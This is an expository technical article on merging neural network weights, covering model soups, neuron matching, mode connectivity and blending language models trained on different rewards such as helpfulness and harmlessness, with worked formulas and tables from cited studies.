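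CLIP models fine-tuned at high learning rates could have a high barrier between them despite their common base, which spoiled the average. This happened at rates of 0.0001 or above, at least five times those that usually worked best. The training method could also spoil the average. Four of the ViT-G models were trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights whose close neighbours also have a low loss. In one variant, each processor tried a different neighbour, and adding those models to the soup caused a large drop in accuracy, while models from the synchronised variant blended well.

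The worst failures came from language models. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned several sizes of BERT and T5, two older text models, 32 times on each of four tasks, with learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.001. For the largest T5, the uniform soup scored 96.0 on recognising positive and negative film reviews, against 96.3 for the best single model. On judging whether sentences are grammatical, it scored 0, which is chance level, against 61.7. The researchers suspected the wide range of settings caused the failures. Greedy soups never did worse than the best single model, and did better in 10 of the 20 combinations of model and task.

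Averaging the weights of fine-tuned models can fail even when the models share a base and a task and each performs well on its own. Choosing which models to include by testing the averages avoids these failures. This is harder to do for values, because it requires a test on which a higher score is always better.

### Why a blend without a shared start can break down

Averaging two networks combines the weights at the same position in each, but the order of hidden units within a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the function the network computes.

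A network with two hidden units is enough to show the damage. It takes a number x and should output x. Its units apply relu, a function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. Unit 1 computes relu(x), unit 2 computes relu(−x), and the output is the first minus the second:

relu(x) − relu(−x) = x

In the first network, unit 1 computes relu(x), unit 2 computes relu(−x), and the output is the first minus the second. For x = 3 this gives 3 − 0 = 3, and for x = −3 it gives 0 − 3 = −3. A second copy has the units swapped, so unit 1 computes relu(−x), unit 2 computes relu(x), and the output is the second minus the first. Both copies output exactly x for every input.

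| Weight | Original | Swapped copy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| From x to unit 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| From x to unit 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| From unit 1 to the output | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| From unit 2 to the output | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The averaged network outputs 0 for every input. At other mixing weights, every weight is 1 − 2λ times its original value. Since the signal passes through two layers, the output is

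f(x; θ(λ)) = (1−2λ)² x

The blended network's output is 64% of the correct value at λ = 0.1 and 25% at λ = 0.25. Averaging the outputs of the same two networks would always give the correct value.

Real networks have far more units to reorder. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) estimate that there are about 10^3498 equivalent orderings for a network with three layers of 512 units, and about 10^55109 for ResNet-50. Two runs that start from different random weights have practically no chance of arriving at the same ordering.

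This account fits the experiments with shared starts. Random weights do not yet settle which unit will detect what, so even copies trained from the same random weights can assign the roles differently. Copies made after early training has settled the roles inherit them. Mismatched roles probably also contributed to the failure of every blend Rofin and colleagues made between DistilGPT-2 and a separately pretrained model.

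### Matching neurons before averaging

If the order of the units is the problem, reordering one network's units before averaging should fix it. Let W be the matrix of weights into a layer, V the matrix of weights out of it, and P a matrix that reorders the layer's units. Replacing W with PW and V with VPᵀ reorders the units without changing what the network computes. In the two-unit example, swapping the copy's units back makes its weights identical to the original's, so averaging the two gives the original network.

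In trained networks the units correspond only roughly, so the task is to find the best match. Ainsworth and colleagues tried three ways of doing this:

- They paired units that responded similarly to the same images.
- They paired units with similar weights, which needs no data and takes seconds. The exact solution is computationally intractable for deeper networks, so their algorithm improves one layer at a time until nothing changes.
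- They trained the ordering itself to lower the loss of the halfway blend, which worked best but cost far more.

All three matching methods removed the barrier between networks that classify handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, matching by weights removed it for ResNet-20 only when the layers were many times wider than usual. On ImageNet, matching cut the barrier by 67%. Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed a pair of networks that no reordering can connect. Matching therefore relies on the kind of solution that ordinary training tends to find, not on a general property of neural networks.

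They also merged two classifiers trained on different data. The first trained on 20% of the examples for half of the classes and 80% for the other half, and the second trained on the reverse. After matching, a blend of their weights had a lower loss across all classes than either classifier, but it did worse than an ensemble of their outputs or a network trained on all the data.

Reordering a network's neurons to align it with a second network may not align it with a third. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) argues that the evidence supports aligning networks pair by pair, but not a single reordering that aligns a network with all the others at once. However, barriers among three networks did shrink as the networks got wider.

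### What width does

*On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) found that as networks became wider, the barrier fell even without reordering neurons, while the correlation between matched neurons hardly changed. This is evidence against the usual explanation for the benefit of width, which was that wider layers offer more possible matches, so a good one is more likely to exist.

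Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, averaged very wide networks with no matching at all. For ResNet-20 at 32 times its normal width, the halfway blend lost 2.7 percentage points of accuracy without matching and 5.1 points after matching by weights. Its loss also stayed low, but only when the researchers rescaled its logits, which had become too small.

Their explanation is that in very wide networks the two endpoints' signals hardly disturb each other. Each passes through the averaged layers, but every layer multiplies it by that endpoint's share of the blend. After L layers,

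f(θ(λ)) ≈ (1−λ)^L f(θ₀) + λ^L f(θ₁)

At the midpoint this amounts to an equal ensemble with shrunken logits. Elsewhere the endpoints contribute very unequally. In a four-layer network at λ = 0.25, the second endpoint contributes 0.25⁴ / (0.25⁴ + 0.75⁴), or about 1.2%, of the combined logits. At λ = 0.4 it contributes about 16%, and at λ = 0.6 about 84%. If the endpoints had different values, the blend would work along the whole line, but its values would be close to those of the nearer endpoint for most of it and would switch near the middle.

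Ito and colleagues checked this relation directly only at the midpoint and only on small image tasks. The relation also failed when they weakened weight decay, a training penalty that keeps weights small. Still, the result means that a blend of two competent models can remain competent even if its outputs don't change in proportion to λ.

### Transformers need more than reordering

Language models are transformers, which have more ways of storing the same function. A transformer carries a list of numbers, the residual stream, from layer to layer. With a common form of normalisation, rotating this whole list doesn't change the function as long as the weights that read from it and write to it rotate to match. There are infinitely many such rotations, and nothing makes two separate training runs settle on the same one.

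Theus and colleagues therefore searched for a rotation of the residual stream as well as an order for the units and attention heads. They first matched the models by their weights, then refined the match by training on the original data to lower the loss of blends with λ between 0.4 and 0.6. The table gives the loss barriers between separately trained models.

| Model and data | Plain average | Reordering only | Reordering and rotation |
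|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 1.69 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | 2.46 | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| Small GPT-2, books | 4.35 | 1.58 | 0.41 |

Matching removed the barrier for the vision models but only reduced it for the language model. A barrier of 0.41 means the worst blend typically gives the correct next token about a third less probability than its endpoints. The GPT-2 models had only six layers, and the matching needed training data and further optimisation. Two models fine-tuned from the same base usually need no matching, because their units and rotations already correspond.

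### A small peak near the endpoints

Accuracy can vary along the line even after a successful match. In November 2026, Kiss and colleagues reported that the accuracy of matched image classifiers peaks slightly near each endpoint and drops towards the middle. They trained 100 ResNet-20 networks at 16 times the normal width and matched them in 50 pairs. At both λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.9, the blend was on average 0.18 percentage points more accurate than the nearer endpoint. The endpoints were about 95% accurate, so this removed nearly 4% of their errors. The gain was 0.12 points at 8 times the normal width and 0.05 at 4 times.

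Two comparisons suggest that the direction matters. Moving towards an unmatched network lowered accuracy by 0.07 points, while moving equally far in a random direction left it unchanged. In a stricter test, the researchers reversed the direction of movement for a random half of the weights. Each weight was still exactly as far from its target, but accuracy fell by 0.08 points.

Both networks in a pair had the same goal, so the peak cannot come from a compromise between goals. In an experiment on values, a slightly better score at λ = 0.1 could likewise come from the model being more competent overall.

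### Connected models that cannot be averaged

Two models can also be "mode connected" along a curve even when the models on the straight line between them perform badly. Yao, Zhang and Tian, in *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (August 2026), found such curves for two kinds of model that earlier work had not covered, one that generates pictures of flowers from random noise and one that matches photographs with captions. For each kind, they trained two models from different random weights, without matching the neurons of one to those of the other.

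They built the path in small steps. At each step they moved some layers partway towards the other model and then rescaled the weights, because averaging unrelated weights makes their spread too small. They then retrained the model until its loss was low again. Moving all the layers at once failed, and so did replacing the optimiser Adam with a simpler one.

Every model on such a path has had extra training, so its low loss does not show that averaging would have worked. If the two endpoint models had different values, the values of the models between them would depend on the retraining data as well as on the endpoints.

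## Same base and same data, different rules learned: when a shared start is not enough

Two models can share a base, a dataset and a training recipe and still learn different rules. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found this in text classifiers fine-tuned from BERT. The runs differed only in the random seed, which set the order of the training examples and, on two of the three tasks, the initial weights of the small output layer. The loss was flat along many of the lines between these models, as expected from the image classifiers, but some lines had a large barrier, and the models on either side of it tended to make different mistakes.

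### Clusters of text classifiers

In MNLI, one of the tasks, a model must judge whether one sentence follows from another. "The landlord thanked the tenant" implies "The tenant was thanked by the landlord", but not "The tenant thanked the landlord". A model that ignores word order and predicts that the second sentence follows whenever the words match will get the last pair wrong, but it can still do well on the ordinary test. The diagnostic set HANS contains many pairs on which such shortcuts fail.

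Juneja and colleagues compared 100 models on MNLI, 100 on QQP (judging whether two questions mean the same thing) and 48 on CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical). They measured the loss at steps of 0.1 in λ on the line between every pair. To compare lines, they used the convexity gap, the largest barrier on any stretch of the line. Suppose the loss at five evenly spaced points is 1.0, 0.5, 0.9, 0.5 and 1.0. The loss never exceeds its value at the endpoints, so the ordinary barrier is zero, but the hump between the two dips gives a convexity gap of 0.4.

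Grouping the models by these gaps produced two clusters per task, with much larger barriers between clusters than within them. The paper shows the barrier heights only in graphs, but it lists each cluster's average scores.

| Task and measure | Ordinary test, larger cluster | Ordinary test, smaller cluster | Diagnostic test, larger cluster | Diagnostic test, smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
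| MNLI, accuracy | 84.4% | 83.9% | 30.1% | 9.6% |
| QQP, F1 score | 0.879 | 0.872 | 0.436 | 0.424 |
| CoLA, correlation | 0.601 | 0.600 | 0.537 | 0.576 |

The smaller MNLI cluster had 12 models, which treated a sentence much like an unordered set of words. The larger cluster was sensitive to sentence structure but also used a shortcut: it tended to accept any clause of the first sentence as true, as if "If the café closed, the landlord complained" implied "The café closed". These rules are only tendencies, since even the larger cluster got most of the word-overlap pairs wrong, and its members near the border behaved a little more like the smaller one. On CoLA, the smaller cluster was a single model, which did better than the others on sentences from unfamiliar sources.

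On QQP, it is hard to rule out that the clusters only separate better models from worse ones, because they differ by seven standard deviations on the ordinary test and only 2.4 on the diagnostic one. Juneja and colleagues accept that the diagnostic set may not capture the real difference between the QQP clusters. The evidence that the models learned different rules is stronger on MNLI, where each cluster does better than the other on one kind of diagnostic pair. Mismatched neurons are an unlikely explanation, since a matching algorithm found nothing to reorder.

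Training only the output layer first, then the whole network, made the barriers much smaller. RoBERTa, which has BERT's architecture but had longer pretraining, showed barriers of similar size but no clear clusters, so barriers can occur without a neat division into two rules.

These results may also explain why Wortsman and colleagues' soups of text models sometimes failed, since an average of models from both clusters can land on the barrier. The diagnostic test alone would not have revealed the barrier, because on lines between the two MNLI clusters, the loss on ordinary examples peaked while the loss on the word-overlap pairs had no matching peak. An experimenter who scores only the trait of interest could therefore see a smooth transition while the blend gets worse on other measures.

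### Image models with a planted cue

In those experiments, the seed determined which rules a model learned. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues controlled the rules through the training data. They added a 3 × 3 pixel box to small pictures, in a position that indicated the correct class. Models trained with the box learned to rely on it, while models trained without it had to recognise the object. To check which rule a model followed, the researchers removed the box, moved it at random, or kept it and swapped the picture behind it. They count two models as following the same rule if the same set of changes leaves both models' loss unaffected.

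The straight line between a box model and an object model had a barrier, even after neuron matching. A curved path with low loss was easy to find:

θ(λ) = (1−λ)²θ₀ + 2λ(1−λ)θ_c + λ²θ₁

Here θ_c is a third set of weights, which the researchers trained to keep the loss low along the curve. At λ = 0.5 it contributes half of the total, so the model there is not a blend of only the two endpoints. Neither rule holds along the whole curve, because somewhere along it the model must stop relying on the box.

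Lubana and colleagues then fine-tuned box models on pictures without boxes. At a small or medium learning rate, the new model usually stayed linearly connected to the old one and still relied on the box whenever it reappeared. At a large learning rate, a barrier formed and the new model no longer relied on the box. But if the box had identified the class in every original training picture, a barrier formed even at a small learning rate. The original model had learned nothing about objects, so it had to learn a new rule to do the task.

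Ordinary accuracy can hide how little fine-tuning has changed a model. In one experiment, 60% of the original pictures had boxes, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on 2,500 pictures without them at a medium learning rate. Accuracy was 75.7% on pictures without boxes but 23.6% on pictures with boxes in random positions. The researchers then added two goals to the fine-tuning: raise the loss along the line between the old and new weights, and make the model's internal features similar with and without the box. Accuracy with random boxes rose to 73.4%. Deliberately creating a barrier helped to change the rule, though the second goal also trained the model directly to ignore the box.

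### Does a flat line mean the same rule?

From these experiments, Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if two good models have no flat straight line between them, even after allowing for reordered neurons, they must follow different rules. They prove this only for a simplified network with one hidden layer. The converse, that a flat line means the same rule, is false, as a model with two weights shows:

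f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are equal in every training example and the correct output is their common value. One model learns the weights (1, 0) and uses only x₁, while the other learns (0, 1) and uses only x₂. Their blend outputs (1−λ)x₁ + λx₂, which is correct on every training example, so the training loss is zero everywhere on the line between them. Given a new input with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the first model outputs 1, the second outputs 0, and the blend outputs 1−λ.

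This is the ideal case for blending values. The blend keeps the skill the models share, and where the models disagree, the blend's answer changes in proportion to λ. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge the exception for linear models. In a simplified setting, they find that two rules can be linearly connected if they are about equally complex.

Khan and colleagues interpolated between two runs of their multiple-choice model that differed only in the seed. Accuracy dipped by only 0.7 percentage points, although the two runs disagreed on 8.3% of decisions. The halfway blend disagreed with one run on 4.2% of decisions and with the other on 4.7%, which add up to 8.9%. Wherever the runs disagreed, the blend had to disagree with at least one of them, and this accounts for at least 8.3 points of that total. The blend therefore gave an answer that matched neither run on at most about 0.6% of decisions.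 On the other decisions where the runs disagreed, it matched each run about equally often. So a path with nearly flat accuracy led to a mixture of the two runs' behaviours, at least as far as the final choices show.

### The evidence from generative language models

No published study appears to have reproduced Juneja and colleagues' clusters in a current generative language model, which would require both interpolating between models and testing which rules they learned. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) came closest in *The Butterfly Effect*. They copied a network, slightly changed one copy's weights, and trained both copies on the same data in the same order, so any barrier between them had to come from that change. Larger and earlier changes led to larger barriers in BERT and in OLMo, a generative model fine-tuned on school maths problems. The researchers did not test whether the OLMo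 models solved the problems by different rules.

Kwok and colleagues also found that more pretraining does not always reduce the barriers. On two of five BERT tasks, the barriers were largest for the base pretrained the longest, at two million steps, and longer pretraining could also increase the barriers in OLMo. The distance between two sets of weights predicted the barrier well in image classifiers but poorly in fine-tuned language models. Raising the learning rate more slowly at the start of training reduced barriers, though they showed this for image classifiers trained from random weights.

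Generative models trained with different random seeds can learn different rules. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes small language models that learn to turn statements into questions, from examples that fit both a rule about sentence structure and a simpler rule about word order. With one mix of training data, most six-layer models followed the structural rule on every test sentence, while some never did. Three-layer models scored around 70%, which means they applied the rules inconsistently. The models did not share a pretrained base, so these clusters of behaviour don't show what happens along the line between fine-tuned weights.

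Other recent tests found mostly flat lines:

- *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) compares language models post-trained by evolution strategies, which try out random weight changes, and by the reinforcement learning method GRPO. Blends at λ = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 stayed close to or above the straight-line expectation for accuracy.
- *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) reports that post-trained models from four families, with 1.5 to 8 billion weights, passed its test of linear mode connectivity. Llama-3.2-1B did not. Its barrier was about 0.15 in the first block of layers and 2.76 in the last, enough to cut the probability of the correct next token about sixteenfold. Versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B with extra pretraining on code or maths left the low-loss region entirely.

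Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, measured behaviour directly in 18 language models. Without changing the weights, they trained one vector per layer and added it to the model's internal activity to produce a habit, such as answering in French or in bullet points. On 369 lines between vectors trained for the same habit with different seeds, the weakest blend on each line kept a median of 100% of the endpoints' effect. This held even for vectors pointing in quite different directions, with a cosine similarity as low as 0.13. The result shows no sign of clusters, but a fixed vector leaves much less room for different rules than full fine-tuning does.

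Weakening the vector had a very different effect. Across four habits, the full vector raised the score for following the habit by 0.434, but half the vector raised it by only 0.077, compared with the 0.217 that linear scaling would give. The same habit can therefore be stable on the path between two models that both have it, yet fade quickly on the path back to a model that lacks it.

### Predicting which pairs will merge

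Testing every blend takes a lot of work, so a quick way to predict which ones will fail would be useful. To look for one, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mergeability*, fine-tuned two versions of CLIP on each of 20 image tasks, which gave 190 pairs of models per version. They merged every pair by five methods and computed 28 measures of how the two models related to each other. They then used a weighted sum of these measures to predict how much of its parents' accuracy each merged model kept. For every test pair, the data used to set the weights excluded at least one of the two tasks.

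The correlation between predicted and actual results ranged from 0.45 to 0.70, depending on the method and the version of CLIP. For plain averaging it was 0.59 and 0.70, so the prediction accounted for roughly 35% and 49% of the variation. That is enough to rank candidates, but not to guarantee that a particular pair will work.

The most consistent sign that two models would merge poorly was a large distance between their gradients, each computed on a few examples of that model's own task. Pairs also merged better when their task vectors were close together and responded most strongly to similar inputs. These relationships held for all five methods and both versions of CLIP. Without the gradient measures, the average correlation fell from 0.54 to 0.40 for one version and from 0.65 to 0.52 for the other.

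Most other measures mattered for some methods and not for others. Plain averaging and task arithmetic had different lists of top predictors, even though averaging two models is the same as task arithmetic with a scaling factor of one half. This counts against treating mergeability as a fixed trait of one fine-tuned model, as *Will it Merge?* (2026) does when it scores how well the knowledge in a single update survives merging with others. Zhou and colleagues point out that the evidence for that view comes from adapters and mainly from one merging method.

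Opposed values would probably do badly on the gradient measure, because examples that reward flattery and examples that reward bluntness push many of the same weights in opposite directions. But Zhou and colleagues predict the accuracy kept on two separate tasks, so a poor predicted score would not show that an intermediate value is impossible.

### How long to fine-tune

Developers usually train each model until it performs best on its own task, but Horoi, Wolf and colleagues (2025) found in *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* that training this long can make merged models worse. They fine-tuned T5 on seven language tasks for up to 2,048 steps and merged the seven models after different amounts of training. Between 256 and 2,048 steps, the separate models improved from 78.2% to 81.9% on average, but merges by six of the seven methods got worse by at least 2.4 points. They attribute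 this decline to late training, when the models mostly memorise a few difficult examples, which merging then erases. The exception, plain averaging, reached 65.2% at 1,024 steps and stayed there, though it was generally worse than the other methods.

For newer generative models, Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, found nearly the reverse. They trained five adapters for Qwen 3.5 models, one each for maths, code, following instructions, multiple languages and refusing harmful requests. Training ran for between a quarter and five times the number of steps that worked best for each adapter alone. Plain averages of all five worked best with short training and lost 14 to 23 points by the longest. With the 4-billion-weight model, maths accuracy fell from 64.8% to 20.3%. TIES, a method that drops small weight changes and resolves conflicts over the direction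 of the rest, improved with training well past the usual stopping point, whereas in T5 it had been among the methods that longer training harmed most.

Adapters alone do not explain the difference, because Horoi and colleagues also merged adapters and found that long training hurt those merges even more. Kozodoi and colleagues point instead to their larger models, their higher adapter rank (16 instead of 8, so the thin matrices are twice as wide) and their constant learning rate, which may have exaggerated the effects of long training. The two studies therefore do not establish a single best training length.

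Refusal behaved much like the skills. The plain average of the 4-billion-weight adapters refused 25.5% of harmful requests at the usual stopping point and 6% after five times as much training, while the best TIES merge refused 68.5%. A plain average of five gives each adapter only a fifth of its full strength, which could explain a low refusal rate but not its decline with longer training. The average loss barrier between pairs of adapters also grew with training but stayed below 0.35, so a moderate barrier between pairs did not guarantee that the average of all five would keep their skills or their refusals.

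## Language models trained on different rewards

To build a reward model, developers ask people to compare pairs of answers, then train a second network to predict which answer people will prefer. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

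A developer can train one copy of a model on a reward for helpfulness and another on a reward for harmlessness. The two copies then share a base but have different values. To get a balance between them, the developer could train a third model on the mixed reward

(1−μ)R₀ + μR₁

where R₀ and R₁ are the two rewards and μ is the importance of the second. But every new balance needs another training run. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, tested whether blends of the first two copies could replace all these runs.

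### One start, one run per reward

Rame and colleagues started all their language models from LLaMA-7B, a 2023 model that had already learned to follow instructions through supervised fine-tuning. They then trained one adapter per reward with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and kept all other settings the same. PPO also penalised each model for drifting from its starting behaviour, which probably helped keep the endpoints close together.

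The five tasks were summarising Reuters news, summarising Reddit posts, answering technical questions, writing film reviews and acting as a helpful assistant. For the summaries, one reward model judged completeness and the other judged faithfulness to the source. These goals can conflict, since a fuller summary has more room for mistakes. In the other three tasks, all the reward models judged whether an answer was adequate, and they differed mainly in how they were built. Those three experiments are therefore closer to blending two measurements of one value than blending two values.

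The researchers extended linear mode connectivity from losses to rewards. Their condition is that each reward should be at least as high as the straight-line expectation:

R_k(θ(λ)) ≥ (1−λ)R_k(θ₀) + λR_k(θ₁)  for k = 0 and 1

They also hypothesised that the blends would be Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other model could score higher on one reward without scoring lower on the other. Nobody knows the true optimum for a language model, so they compared the blends with models trained on mixed rewards.

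### The trade-off curves

For each pair of rewards, Rame and colleagues plotted one reward against the other as λ changed. In all five tasks, the curve lay above the straight line between the endpoints and passed through the point reached by a model trained on an equal mix of the two rewards.

For the two summary tasks, they also trained models on a range of other reward mixtures. They compared the curve for these models with the curve for the blends by measuring the area between each curve and an ideal point, where a smaller area is better. On news, the blends scored 0.367 and the models trained on mixed rewards scored 0.340. On Reddit posts, the figures were 1.176 and 1.186. Blending the models from two training runs therefore gave about the same choice of trade-offs as training a separate model on each mixture.

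Doubling the length of training did not harm the blends, either for news summaries or for image captioning. Longer training often did harm the merges of five or more specialists, but each blend here combined only two models doing the same task.

One experiment outside language involved more clearly opposed habits. The researchers trained a simulated humanoid to run, using a "risky" reward for speed alone and a "cautious" reward that subtracted a penalty for forceful movements. The blends again scored above the straight line, though a humanoid trained with half the penalty did slightly better.

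### Summaries along the line

Rame and colleagues print eleven summaries of one news story, about mobs in Malawi killing people they suspected of being vampires. The summary from the completeness model (λ = 0) covers the killings, the supposed vampires and the no-go zones declared by the United Nations and the US embassy, and stops mid-sentence at the length limit. The full summary from the faithfulness model (λ = 1) is "Malawi vigilante violence has caused widespread panic and death."

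The summaries between the two endpoints stay grammatical and tend to lose detail as λ rises. For example, they mention the no-go zones up to λ = 0.7 but not from 0.8 onward. On this one story, the outcome resembles a graded blend.

Some details do not fit that pattern. A death toll of nine appears at λ = 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 but in neither endpoint's summary. Mobs arrest suspected vampires in the summaries from 0.5 to 0.8, but the authorities make arrests at 0.9. A blend's summary can therefore be fluent and intermediate in length but describe events differently from its neighbours' summaries.

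The researchers measured perplexity to check fluency on more than one story. Perplexity is high when another language model assigns a text low probability, as it would with garbled writing. The perplexity of the blends' summaries was between the endpoints' values, which is good evidence that fluency did not break down, at least in summaries of up to 32 tokens.

### Why nearby peaks favour a blend

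The theory behind these results treats each reward as a hill in the space of weights and assumes that each training run has reached the top of its own hill. In the simplest case the hills are round:

R_i(θ) = R_i(θ_i) − η_i‖θ − θ_i‖²

Here η_i sets how fast reward i falls as the weights move away from the peak θ_i. The peak of the mixed reward then lies exactly on the line between the endpoints, at

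λ = μη₁ / ((1−μ)η₀ + μη₁)

So the best blend is as good as a model trained on the mixed reward, but its mixing weight λ may differ from μ. If the second hill is four times as steep as the first, the best λ for an equal mix of the rewards is 0.8.

Round hills also explain why the blends beat the straight line. Let Δ be the reward the first model would lose by moving all the way to the second model's weights. Moving a share λ of the way loses only λ²Δ, so the halfway blend loses a quarter of Δ, compared with half on the straight line. Blends of any two models at the tops of smooth, nearby hills will beat the line in this way. A score above the line is therefore good evidence that the blend works but weak evidence that it is close to the best possible compromise.

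Real hills are steeper in some directions than in others. Rame and colleagues extend the analysis to this case by assuming that the two hills have their steep and shallow directions in common, though not the same steepness in each. Every direction then has its own ideal λ, while a blend has just one for all of them. Let M be the largest factor by which the steepness of the two hills differs in any direction. If both models have the same Δ, the bound for an equal mix simplifies to

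shortfall of the best blend ≤ (Δ/4) · ((M−1)/(M+1))²

The shortfall is zero if the hills have the same shape (M = 1), at most 2.8% of Δ for M = 2, and at most 16.7% for M = 10.

These guarantees require the endpoints to be close enough for the quadratic approximation to hold. They also require both runs to have reached their peaks, which is doubtful for language models trained for only one or two passes through the data under a penalty for drifting. Finally, the user's preference must be a fixed weighted sum of the two rewards. The researchers acknowledge that weighted sums cannot represent every human preference. For example, a developer may want the most helpful model that stays below some limit on harm.

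### Where blends fall below a model trained for the mixture

The advantage of blending shrank as the rewards became less alike. Rame and colleagues found that blends did better than models trained on the mixed reward when the two rewards were similar measures of caption quality, but worse when one of them was METEOR, which conflicted with the others.

In image generation, too, blends did well with two rewards for beauty, but they did less well than mixed-reward training once the researchers added a reward for images that a filter classified as safe. Poor images triggered the filter less often, so this reward conflicted with the other two. The researchers expect blends to do even worse when rewards are fully opposed, because the endpoints move further apart and M grows.

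Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, show the problem with a "model" that has just two weights, x and y, and these rewards:

r₀ = −(x−1)² − (y−1)²
r₁ = −(x−3)² − 4(y+1)²

The two rewards are equally sensitive to x, but the second is four times as sensitive to y. The optimum for an equal mix is therefore halfway from the first peak to the second in x but 80% of the way in y, so no single λ reaches it.

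| Point (x, y) | Score on the equal mix |
|---|---|
| First endpoint (1, 1) | −10 |
| Second endpoint (3, −1) | −4 |
| Straight-line expectation at λ = 0.5 | −7 |
| Blend at λ = 0.5 (2, 0) | −3.5 |
| Best blend, λ ≈ 0.71 (2.43, −0.43) | −2.86 |
| Best point anywhere (2, −0.6) | −2.6 |

The halfway blend scores far above the straight line between the two models' scores, but still 0.9 below the optimum. Choosing λ by testing several blends, instead of setting it equal to μ, closes about 70% of that gap. The rest remains because the optimal weights do not lie on the line between the two models' weights.

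### Training with the blend in mind

Xie and colleagues train each endpoint on a mix of rewards weighted toward one of them, to move the line closer to the best compromises. In the two-weight example, they replace the pure rewards with a 60:40 mix and a 40:60 mix. The halfway blend of the two resulting models scores about −2.60, almost exactly the optimum.

The mixing weight then has to account for what each endpoint already contains. Suppose that one endpoint trained on 70% helpfulness and 30% harmlessness, and the other on the reverse. For a 60:40 balance in favour of helpfulness, the share a of the first endpoint must satisfy

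0.7a + 0.3(1−a) = 0.6

which gives a = 0.75. An 80:20 balance would need a = 1.25, which lies beyond the endpoint, so this method trades some reach for accuracy in the middle.

The researchers used Llama-2 7B to compare their method with plain blends and with a method that combines the endpoints' logits. They measured the area each trade-off curve covers, so here a larger number is better.

| Rewards | Plain blend | Combined logits | Bone Soup |
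|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | 1.06 | 1.08 | 1.24 |
| Helpfulness and humour | 1.12 | 1.09 | 1.24 |
| Faithfulness and human preference, in summaries | 0.61 | 0.62 | 1.12 |

Plain blends and combined logits scored almost the same, as expected if averaging weights approximates averaging logits. Bone Soup scored clearly better, though part of the gain may come from an extra step that moves the finished blend further from the starting model. In a separate test with three rewards for long answers, models trained on the mixed reward outperformed plain blends, and Bone Soup outperformed both. All scores came from reward models and GPT-4.

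In *Conditional Language Policy*, Wang, Kidambi and colleagues, including Ramé (2024), go further and train one model for many balances of rewards at once, with the user's reward weights as an input. According to *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026), the method feeds these weights into the attention layers, where a transformer combines information from different words. On two summarisation datasets, the trained model gave better trade-offs between rewards than existing approaches. *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (2026) is a more recent example of joint training.

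All these remedies require both rewards during training, so they can't help someone who has downloaded two finished models and wants a compromise between them.

### Removing the examples on which values conflict

*VC-Soup* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, March 2026) changes the training data instead of the rewards. It uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips reinforcement learning and trains the model directly on pairs of answers, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Each value has its own dataset of pairs. An answer that people preferred for its helpfulness may be the more harmful of the two, so the helpfulness data can teach the opposite of the harmlessness data.

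To find such pairs, the researchers score both answers with a reward model for each value. The gap g for a value is the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's, in standard deviations. For n values, the consistency of the pair is

VC = (g₁ + … + g_n) / (√n · √(g₁² + … + g_n²))

This is the cosine of the angle between the vector of gaps and the direction in which all values favour the preferred answer equally. With two values, it works out as follows.

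| Gap in helpfulness | Gap in harmlessness | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.32 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 |

The researchers discard every pair below a threshold and train one model per value on the remaining pairs. A threshold of 0.71 keeps only pairs where neither value favours the rejected answer.

Filtering should help because a pair with gaps of 2 and −1 pushes the helpfulness model towards an answer that the harmlessness model learns to avoid. Without such pairs, the two models should stay closer together, and Xu and colleagues bound the loss of a blend by that distance:

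L(θ(λ)) ≤ (1−λ)L(θ₀) + λL(θ₁) + ½λ(1−λ)K‖θ₀ − θ₁‖²

where K is the largest curvature of the loss. The last term limits the barrier. When they measured the trained models, the filtered task vectors were indeed closer together and pointed in more similar directions. But two identical models would satisfy this bound perfectly, so it matters how much of the original difference in values is left.

### What filtering gained and what it cost

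The experiments used LLaMA2-7B with adapters and tested two pairs of values. The data for helpfulness and harmlessness were about 160,000 comparisons collected by Anthropic, and the data for helpfulness and safety were 10,000 comparisons from the BeaverTails dataset. Xu and colleagues compared their method, VC-Soup, with plain blends, training on one value after another, two ways of training on several values together, and a merging method that makes the task vectors less correlated. VC-Soup had the best trade-off curves on both datasets.

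For helpfulness and harmlessness, they also tested filtering and blending separately. Higher scores are better.

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B before DPO | −0.27 | −0.52 |
| Helpfulness model, all data | 2.37 | −2.56 |
| Harmlessness model, all data | −1.62 | 1.12 |
| Blend of these two | 1.62 | −0.01 |
| Helpfulness model, filtered data | 2.10 | 0.12 |
| Harmlessness model, filtered data | 1.25 | 0.71 |
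| Blend of these two (VC-Soup) | 2.20 | 0.57 |

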